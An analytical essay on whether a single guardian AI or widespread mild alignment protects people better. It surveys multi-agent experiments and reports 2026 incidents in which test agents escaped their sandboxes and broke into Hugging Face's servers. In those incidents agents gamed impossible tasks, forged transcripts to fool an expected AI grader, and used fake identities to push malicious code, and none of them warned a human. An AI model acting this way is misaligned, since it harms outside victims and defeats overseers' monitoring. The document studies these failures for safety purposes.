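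MacAskill tentatively thought an international project was feasible and desirable, but he admits that the United States might reject the switches. He suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. He is now more hesitant about the idea because he thinks it more likely than before that AI progress will speed up only modestly when AIs do the research, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Both would make a monopoly less necessary.

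#### A treaty AI built by rivals

MacAskill's coalition initially excludes China. In AI 2027, a 2025 forecast written as a story, the United States and China jointly build an AI to enforce a treaty between them. Such an AI would be a guardian with a narrow job and would obey an agreement instead of a person.

Each country would have a strong motive to search the system for loyalties that the other had hidden in it. This would provide some of the outside scrutiny that a single national project lacks. It would work only if both countries were similarly good at detecting such loyalties, and a country that was far behind might sign without understanding what it had agreed to.

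The AI would also protect only what the treaty covers. Two governments could agree to leave each other alone and use their shared guardian against their own citizens. If they relied on their existing AI systems to design the guardian, those systems could make their own bargain with each other. This happens in one of the scenario's endings, where the joint AI serves the misaligned systems that built it and eventually kills humanity.

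In the comments on Davidson and Hadshar's note, one person replied that the argument for merging the American and Chinese projects is probably stronger than the argument for merging the American ones. The US government can regulate a race between American companies, but no government can regulate a race between the United States and China. Hadshar thought the two countries were very unlikely to agree to work together.

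#### Models that refuse to help

A developer could also train every model to refuse to help anyone seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends rules requiring AI systems to obey the law and not help anyone evade a project's security or insert secret loyalties. These rules are close to mild alignment because they require only restraint. They would restore some of the protection that people provide today when they refuse illegal orders.

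As with other kinds of restraint, one exception may be enough to cause a disaster. A plotter who controls a project could use an internal version without the safeguards, or retrain a model to remove them, instead of having to persuade the public model. The report therefore recommends security that works even against senior executives. It suggests that different teams control different stages of development, and that several trusted parties keep a digital fingerprint of each finished model to detect later changes. It also recommends that independent groups test whether the rules hold in unusual situations and try to break into the project.

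The rules against human coups are themselves hard to write. During a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may give opposite orders, and both may claim to have the law on their side. An AI that always obeys the president could help him carry out a coup, while one that decides for itself has taken on some of the power of a court. If it decides wrongly and resists correction, the rule against human coups will have made an AI takeover more likely.

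A guardian AI would sometimes have to use force, so its legitimate actions would resemble a power grab more often than those of other AI systems. For example, shutting down a foreign data centre could look very much like helping one country dominate another. A rule against seizing power is therefore harder to apply to a guardian than to a thousand ordinary AI systems. The guardian needs a law or treaty that defines when it may act and who decides.

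### What governments had done by October 2026

Supporters of a single project have had some political success. By April 2025, a commission of the US Congress had called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. But by early October 2026, the United States had not merged its leading AI projects, and no group of countries had founded an organisation like the one MacAskill describes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still competing to build the best models.

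Davidson and Hadshar argue that centralisation is not inevitable. Rising costs should reduce the number of projects, but more than one can survive if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop. Governments will want a large role for national security reasons, but they can have one through contracts and partnerships without taking over the whole industry. Davidson and Hadshar worry most that once AIs can do AI research, the leading company might improve its systems so quickly that nobody can catch up. This could happen without any government decision, leaving the world with a single project that had no legislative approval and was not controlled by any treaty.

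## Experiments with one faulty or one supervising agent in a group

Researchers can test on a small scale whether one bad AI system spoils the result for a group, and whether a good one can rescue it. They have several language models, called agents in this role, talk and make decisions together, and they make one of them greedy, faulty or powerful. The agents play for imaginary fish and tokens or solve programming exercises, so the results are only distantly related to a world with a guardian AI, but they are some of the few measurements available.

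### One greedy agent at a shared lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five agents running the same model share a resource. In one scenario, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, the agents choose their catches privately, then see and discuss one another's catches. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish die out. The other two scenarios, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

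Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs per scenario. Most models used up the resource within a month or two. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3% of its runs.

They then gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle into a routine before adding a fifth, which was told to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate fell to 33.3%, and the average catch per agent fell by almost half. Some groups coped with the newcomer. In one run, it took a large catch in its first month but took less after the others had talked to it. Out of 15 runs in each condition, eight groups survived without the newcomer and five survived with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

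Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, found that a better-prepared offender did much more damage. They made one of four agents in GovSim uncooperative. Another model wrote several 12-month plans for that agent, discarded those that broke the rules, picked the best by criteria such as profit and persuasiveness, and revised it every month. Groups of GPT-5-mini agents always lasted 12 months when everyone cooperated, but only 20% of the time with an uncooperative member. For GPT-4.1-mini, the survival rate fell from 100% to zero.

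On a combined measure of how well the group was doing, a single unchecked plan reduced GPT-4.1-mini groups to 51% of their normal score, and the full planning procedure reduced them to 16%. Agents that grabbed as much as possible destroyed the lake fastest, while agents that lied about their intentions let it last longer. Groups of agents running Mistral-7B, a weaker model, failed in the first month even when all of them were supposed to cooperate.

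The survival of the lake depends on the total catch, although these collapses seem to follow a weakest-link rule. Suppose three of four agents take 10 tons each and the fourth takes 25. The stock falls to 90 tons, then 70, then 30, and the lake is empty in the fourth month. If the three cut their catches to 8 tons each, the total would be 49 and the lake would refill every month. Well-behaved agents can therefore make up for a moderately greedy one by catching a little less themselves. They can't make up for an agent that takes more than 50 tons, and GovSim lets any agent ask for everything in the lake. The weakest-link rule applies to such an agent, because no restraint by the others can save the fish.

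### Whether good company is enough

All the agents in the groups above ran on the same model, but Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, mixed models from six companies: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Alibaba's Qwen Plus. Five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. An agent gets back only 0.32 tokens for each one it contributes, so a selfish agent gives nothing, although all five would end the round with 32 tokens if they gave everything.

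In groups where every agent ran the same model and none could communicate, Qwen never gave anything, and Grok gave something in only 16% of its decisions. But when one Qwen agent joined four Claude agents that could talk to it, the average contribution was 19.5 tokens out of 20. In groups that contained both Qwen and Grok, those two models' contributions fell towards zero by the last round. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that peer pressure can contain one defector but not two.

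The paper's own figures cast some doubt on this. In one mixed group with Qwen but not Grok, agents gave something in only 85.5% of decisions. The groups with both defectors ranged from 80.5% to 90%, and several did at least as well. If the other four members always gave something, Qwen did so in little more than a quarter of the rounds. Qwen may have cooperated with the four Claude agents because they all behaved alike, rather than because they were a majority. Copies of one model share their faults, but they may also be better at upholding a common standard. This is a guess, since there were only two runs per group and no margins of error.

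### One inspector or a critical team

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) offers the closest comparison between one good supervisor and a small improvement in every agent. The researchers took six existing systems of two to five agents, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and made one agent in each faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting mistakes into its messages. The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging the quality of texts.

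Teams that passed work along a chain lost 23.7 points out of 100 on average, and teams of equals lost 10.5. Teams with a hierarchy lost 5.5, probably because an agent at the top could compare several answers to the same problem. The size of this advantage is unclear, because Huang and colleagues put the hierarchy's losses at 12.1% and 9.2% in their conclusion. But the three structures ranked in the same order for both models and both kinds of fault.

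Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies on the more vulnerable teams. In one, they added an inspector agent that read every message and corrected any errors it found. In the other, they told every existing member to challenge the work it received. The table shows the percentage of 164 programming problems that a chain of three agents solved.

| | Agent with faulty instructions | Errors inserted into messages |
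|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| One faulty agent, no remedy | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Every member challenges the others | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| One inspector | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both remedies | 75.0 | 73.8 |

One faulty agent reduced the team's correct solutions by more than two-fifths, and either remedy recovered at least three-quarters of the loss. The inspector did better against faulty instructions and the critical team did better against inserted errors, but only by six or seven problems. With both remedies, the team solved at most three more problems than with the better one alone. For this kind of work, a good supervisor and a more careful team seem to be close substitutes.

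This depends on whether the checkers can recognise a mistake. In one example, the other agents noticed a bug but accepted the same faulty code when it included a comment saying the bug had been fixed. According to Huang and colleagues, comments like this could mislead all six systems. An inspector that runs on the same model as the other agents might well be misled too.

The inspector in these tests was also always honest. The damage was somewhat greater when Huang and colleagues put the fault in an agent that gave instructions than when they put it in one that followed them. One team of agents solved 22.0% of the problems with a faulty product manager and 26.8% with a faulty programmer. Another solved 25.3% when the agent giving instructions was faulty and 29.3% when the agent following them was.

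### Good and bad leaders

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, varied the leader's character directly. They used a version of GovSim with eight agents and six rounds, in which the resource grew by a random amount each round. The leader proposed a policy, saw how much everyone had actually taken, and opened the discussion with a report, but could not punish anyone or limit their catches. The table gives the results for GPT-4o agents instructed to be truthful.

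| Leader | Runs in which the resource survived |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Competitive (wants to do better than the others) | 0% |
| Individualistic (wants the most for itself) | 40% |
| Altruistic (helps the group even at its own expense) | 80% |
| Prosocial (wants the group as a whole to do well) | 90% |
| Elected every round | 63% |

One well-meaning leader with no power to enforce anything therefore made success probable where failure had been certain. This is the strongest support in these experiments for relying on a single good agent. But part of the difference between leaders comes from how much they took for themselves. Competitive leaders took about 35 units per round and prosocial ones about 5, while a full stock could support about 6 per agent on average. A competitive leader could ruin the group by taking so much, even if nobody followed its advice.

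The figures also show how confident a group should be in a leader it can't replace. If a permanent leader is prosocial with probability q and competitive otherwise, the resource survives with probability 0.9q, which exceeds the 63% survival rate under elections only if q is above 70%. This calculation is not in the paper, and it is somewhat unfair to elections, because the elected groups also contained losing candidates, many of them selfish, who kept fishing. In groups with mostly generous candidates, the survival rate under elections was also 90%.

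Elections helped partly because voters could tell the candidates apart, and competitive candidates often received no votes. But a misaligned AI that wanted to become a guardian would have good reason to present itself as prosocial when campaigning. In some conditions where the instructions allowed lying, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents gave individualistic candidates considerable support.

#### A manager who can punish

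In most of the experiments by Seyedin and colleagues, a manager saw every contribution and could spend up to 10 tokens per round on punishments and another 10 on rewards. Each token changed another agent's earnings by three. Groups of Grok agents gave something in 16% of decisions without a manager or any communication, and in every decision with a manager. Agents in all the mixed groups gave something in 99% to 100% of decisions with an elected manager, including in groups that had done worse without one.

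By this measure the manager recovered nearly the whole loss. But Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero as cooperation, so a group in which everyone gives a single token also scores 100%. Claude agents that could talk to one another gave an average of 19.9 tokens without a manager, 19.9 under a Grok manager and 10.0 under a Qwen manager. A poor supervisor seems to have been worse than none, though the figures come from separate experiments, and those with managers come from only two runs each. Neither manager handed out any punishments or rewards in those runs, so the drop under Qwen must have come from the manager's presence, messages and example.

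Groups rarely voted out a manager. Groups of a single model never replaced theirs in 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in four of 48. The opposition usually split its votes among several candidates. When the job came with a salary of five tokens per round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents, which had not traded favours before, began privately offering deals for votes. If a guardian benefited from its position, regular elections might do little to remove a bad one.

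### Making every agent more cooperative

Piatti and colleagues also tried to improve all the agents at once. They added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. Agents that couldn't talk to each other overused the resource by 22% more than those that could.

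The added sentence told the agents how much they could safely take, so it may have helped more by doing that calculation for them than by making them care more about the group. When a model had to choose a catch on its own, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, and models that were better at this kept the resource going much longer. Since all five agents received the sentence, the test also doesn't show whether four well-informed agents could cope with a greedy fifth.

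Greater ability doesn't always make agents more cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents of the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another, or a group whose members couldn't. Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, slightly more than the human players in an earlier experiment. Agents using OpenAI's o1-mini, which is trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 5.4 on average and gave a quarter of their tokens or less in 69% of decisions. They often argued that giving nothing would maximise their own payoff.

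The comparison covered models available in early 2025, with five runs for most of them and only one each for o1-preview and the strongest setting of o3-mini. Reasoning models also differed from each other, and o3-mini at its medium setting always joined the group with sanctions and consistently contributed about 11 tokens. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that smarter agents will cooperate, but it doesn't show that reasoning generally makes them selfish.

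Under the rules of this game, many slightly helpful agents could also do a supervisor's job. In a group of seven, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20 instead of contributing them. Each token another member spends on punishment takes three from the target. If each of the other six spends one token, the free rider loses 18 and would have done better to contribute. No member needs to be strong or make a large sacrifice, as long as nearly all of them act.

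The agents preferred rewarding good behaviour to punishing bad behaviour. Human players used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while no model used more than 0.88, and GPT-4o used almost no punishments. This worked well in groups where hardly anyone was free-riding. Because no group had a deliberately hostile member, the experiment can't show whether agents that prefer rewards would stand up to one.

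### From tokens to powerful AI systems

The supervisors in these experiments are much weaker than a guardian AI would be. The manager in the token game can take away some of an agent's earnings but can't stop it from acting, and the other agents can't attack the manager. Huang's inspector has more control in one respect, since it can rewrite every message before anyone acts on it, but a guardian facing independent rivals couldn't do that. The agents are also near equals, so the results don't show how much stronger a guardian has to be than its rivals.

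The damage in these experiments is also mild. A team that fails a programming problem goes on to the next, and researchers can refill an empty lake for another run. A supervisor that catches 90% of errors is very useful for programming, but missing the other 10% could be disastrous if each were a pathogen.

Cooperation in these games is also different from care for people. Seyedin and colleagues told their agents to maximise their own total earnings, so an agent may have contributed out of self-interest, to avoid punishment. No humans depend on the lake or the pool, and a group of AI systems could manage a resource perfectly for its own members while leaving people with nothing. The worst behaviour also usually came from instructions. Researchers told the newcomer to be greedy and the competitive leader to compete, so the damage they did is not evidence of how often models would become hostile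 without such instructions.

Newer models might behave differently, since even the June 2026 experiments used models such as GPT-4o and Grok 3, which were well behind the best ones by then. Most groups had two to eight members, although *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) extends similar games to hundreds of agents.

Some recent tests follow the two rules more strictly than GovSim. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) includes a weakest-link game for ten agents, similar to the one people played in the laboratory. If all ten make the greatest effort, each gains 10, but if one makes no effort, the other nine lose 10 each.

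*M3-BENCH* (2026) includes the opposite case, in which five agents each receive 8 if at least one of them volunteers, and each volunteer gives up 3. The group can still fail. If selfish agents choose independently and all volunteer with the same probability, that probability is about 22% in equilibrium, and nobody volunteers 29% of the time. An experiment closer to the choice between a guardian and mild alignment would have to give one agent the power to disable the others, and make the welfare of people outside the game depend on the result.

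## What groups of AI agents did in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the agents in laboratory games, they harmed somebody outside the test. About 1,200 of them were in contact with one another, and any agent that learned of the attack could join it, stay out, try to stop it or warn a person.

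Most of the evidence comes from two reports published on the same day in August 2026. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning.

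OpenAI decided which dates METR could examine, and it could remove confidential details. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out.

### From an impossible task to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret piece of text. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart from one another and from the internet. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages.

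Agents that couldn't solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to calculate the secret text without using the flaw. METR believes they could have submitted this for full marks. But the agents wrongly expected an AI grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them, so hundreds of them worked on deceiving it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked.

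Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator privileges over parts of its systems and copied four private code repositories. They showed no sign of hostility towards the company and targeted it only because it seemed likely to have something useful.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare and unexpected combination of circumstances, but some agents had behaved similarly in May, while OpenAI was training them on tasks unrelated to hacking. One agent, assigned to complete a spreadsheet from files it couldn't reach, tried to get onto the internet through the same software store. Another left a note there asking other agents for a missing protein file. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded its models for this kind of cheating, which then became more common. The hacking test probably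 made a serious attack more likely, but it didn't create the underlying behavior.

The agents were very generous to one another. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated to end its run for such an experiment, but gave in after others urged it to, reasoning "Sacrifice rational." The agents' skill at cooperating made them more dangerous to people outside the group, which matters for anyone hoping that AI systems will learn to cooperate.

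### What the other five hundred did

About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR gives no breakdown of the other 500, but many of them probably never had to decide whether to join, so their staying out doesn't show restraint. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly joined. That group therefore includes at most about 53 of the agents that stayed out. The other 450 or so had already left the board, reached it less than four hours before the attack, or arrived after it had begun.

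Some agents objected, but more often they noticed the problem and carried on. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. One that carried on justified it with the words "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR did not count the refusals, and it searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew they were out of bounds, so there may have been more.

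One objection did change what the group did. An agent had found a way to send email from a hacked account and asked the others whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent forbade this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The veto carries the name of the agent that had found the first working Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers, so its restraint about deceiving a person by email did not extend to breaking into a company.

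No agent warned a human. METR searched all its transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some treated it as outside their task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone. A few posted warnings on the message board instead, where mostly attackers would read them.

Neither METR nor OpenAI describes an agent that tried to stop the attack. The lack of reported resistance is weaker evidence than the absence of warnings, because none of METR's twelve searches of the full set of transcripts was for resistance. Agents did quarrel and veto one another's actions, but in the cases METR describes, they were usually protecting their own projects.

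### Who ended the attack

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process shut them down, but doesn't know what it was. Activity had already fallen substantially by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It did not know whose agents were behind the attack. OpenAI named its own models as the attackers five days after the announcement. It had found the connection on 20 July, while investigating a separate alert about its own systems, and only then shut down the tests.

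OpenAI could have acted earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to agents that were using an earlier message board, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the agents overloaded the software store in early July, OpenAI replaced it, which erased their messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were exchanging messages again the next day. A warning from one of the agents might have achieved little, because people had already seen the message board and let the agents continue.

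Hugging Face also used AI, but to investigate the attack rather than to fight it. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers and reconstructed about 17,600 events. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access through a programme for trusted defenders. The incident shows a drawback of putting the same crude restraint into every AI system, because models that refuse all work resembling an attack also refuse to help the victim.

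No guardian AI took part at any stage. Hugging Face's staff stopped the remaining attackers by cancelling the credentials and access they relied on. That worked because the agents still depended on things people controlled, so it is little evidence that people could stop a superhuman system that could keep its access or do without it.

### Copies of one model

The attackers' decisions were far from independent, so the attack is weak evidence that a large majority of AI systems will join in wrongdoing once it starts. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a single research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents and never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The copies also had similar tasks and read one another's messages.

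Statisticians have a way to adjust for this when they survey people who resemble one another, such as members of the same household. If n answers have an average correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent answers. With an invented correlation of 0.5, the 533 agents that were on the board early count as two. The incident is good evidence about how this research model behaves under these conditions, and poor evidence about what a population of systems from ten different developers would do.

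A rough comparison suggests that even two models from one company can differ in how often their agents join an attack. Of the transcripts OpenAI selected because the agent had used the message board, 1,074 came from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If 5% of 700 attackers were Sol agents, roughly 35 of the 122 joined the attack, or 29%, compared with 62% for the research model. METR doesn't make this comparison, and the Sol agents may have had less time or easier tasks.

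Using a variety of models gives only limited protection. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found a key and code that the earlier agents had left in the software store. OpenAI reports that they used these to regain administrator access. A model that would never have found a way in by itself can still use one that another model has found, so a single badly behaved model may make it easier for all the others to break in.

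### The British test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a similar problem later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, an agent went outside the simulation and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

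Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. If each run independently has that chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one in 20 does is

1 − (112/122)²⁰ ≈ 82%

The average conceals large differences between the models. The last column of the table uses the same formula and is not AISI's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Chance of at least one in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 99% |
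| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 44% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | Too few runs to tell |

The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs, but this doesn't prove they are safe, because a failure rate of almost 7% would produce that result one time in twenty. The table supports the concern about the weakest link. A user who ran only Sol would probably get through 20 runs without an incident, but anyone who shared the internet with both models would still be exposed to what Mythos 5 did.

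AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents internet access, so none of these figures is a failure rate for ordinary use. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, although agents sometimes misbehaved without being misled in this way. It is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to the institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

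The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by Mythos 5. When failures cluster, the chance of at least one failure in 20 runs is lower than 82%, but each failure is likely to be larger.

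OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to use the message board the longer they could work. Developers who measure this rate on short tasks may therefore underestimate it for agents that work for days.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that another organisation besides AISI disclosed further cases of such behaviour on the same day, and that some of the attempts succeeded. Rare failures add up across testers as well as across runs, and the world is exposed to all of them.

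### When a refusal protects people

In the most serious case in Britain, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer still refused the code, and Scientific American reports that the institute found no evidence of harm to anyone.

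The maintainer and the agent that stayed out of the Hugging Face attack both refused to take part in something harmful, but only the maintainer's refusal protected anybody. Refusing avoids adding to a harm, and it also prevents or reduces the harm when the attacker needs the cooperation of whoever refuses. The malicious code couldn't enter the project without a maintainer's approval, whereas the attack on Hugging Face could easily proceed without one agent in 700.

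This helps explain when mild restraint in AI systems is enough. If a harmful plan depends on a particular system, such as the one that runs a bank's payments, restraint in that system blocks the plan. Soldiers who refuse to join a coup can protect a country in the same way if the plotters can't replace them. Restraint achieves much less when any of a thousand copies can take over the task. Even if nine-tenths of the 533 agents had refused, about 53 would still have been available, and a few agents made the decisive discoveries.

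The maintainer's case also shows that a defender need not be stronger than the attacker. An ordinary volunteer defeated the agent's plan by rejecting one change to one project. A second person, who suspected that the code was malicious, opened it only in an isolated environment. But AISI warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. An agent can also approach many projects, and it needs only one maintainer to give in.

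Warning a human takes far fewer cooperative agents than abstaining does, because one good warning can be enough, which makes it closer to a best-shot good. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of alerting somebody, the chance of at least one warning would be 70%. With a 1% chance each, it would be almost certain. A slight willingness to report wrongdoing, spread over many systems, could therefore protect people where slight restraint would not. This is an inference from the best-shot rule, and the incident itself is discouraging because no agent gave a warning.

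For this to work, agents would need somewhere to send warnings and people who took them seriously. The agents would also have to be fairly accurate. If 20,000 agents each had a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, their developer would receive about 200 false alarms and could easily miss a real warning among them. Copies would again be less useful than a varied group, because they may all overlook the same danger.

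### A supervisor that the agents expected

After the attack, OpenAI tried two safeguards that it uses in its products but had left out of the tests. The first is the standard instructions and software around each agent, which OpenAI found could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to break into systems outside their task. The second is another model that reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript that OpenAI checked. These safeguards resemble the two remedies in the laboratory study of faulty agents, where researchers either told every team member to be more critical or added an inspector.

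A hundredfold improvement would be very valuable even if it made no agent perfectly safe. In the earlier example of 1,000 AI systems, an improvement of that size raised the chance of safety without a guardian from almost zero to 90%. But OpenAI's results are preliminary and concern its own safeguards, and the reviewing model judged records from agents that had never tried to get past it.

Agents may behave quite differently toward a supervisor they know about. The agents in July believed that an AI grader would read their transcripts, but they kept cheating. They developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and METR found clear signs of such forgeries in at least 96 transcripts. All the forgeries it found were small, obvious tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to find.

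The imaginary grader could only have failed the agents on a test. If a guardian AI could shut down hostile systems, they would have a much stronger reason to deceive or disable it. As far as METR could tell, by 13 July the agents had not managed to erase any of their past actions from the record. Nobody knows how much more capable they would have needed to be to succeed.
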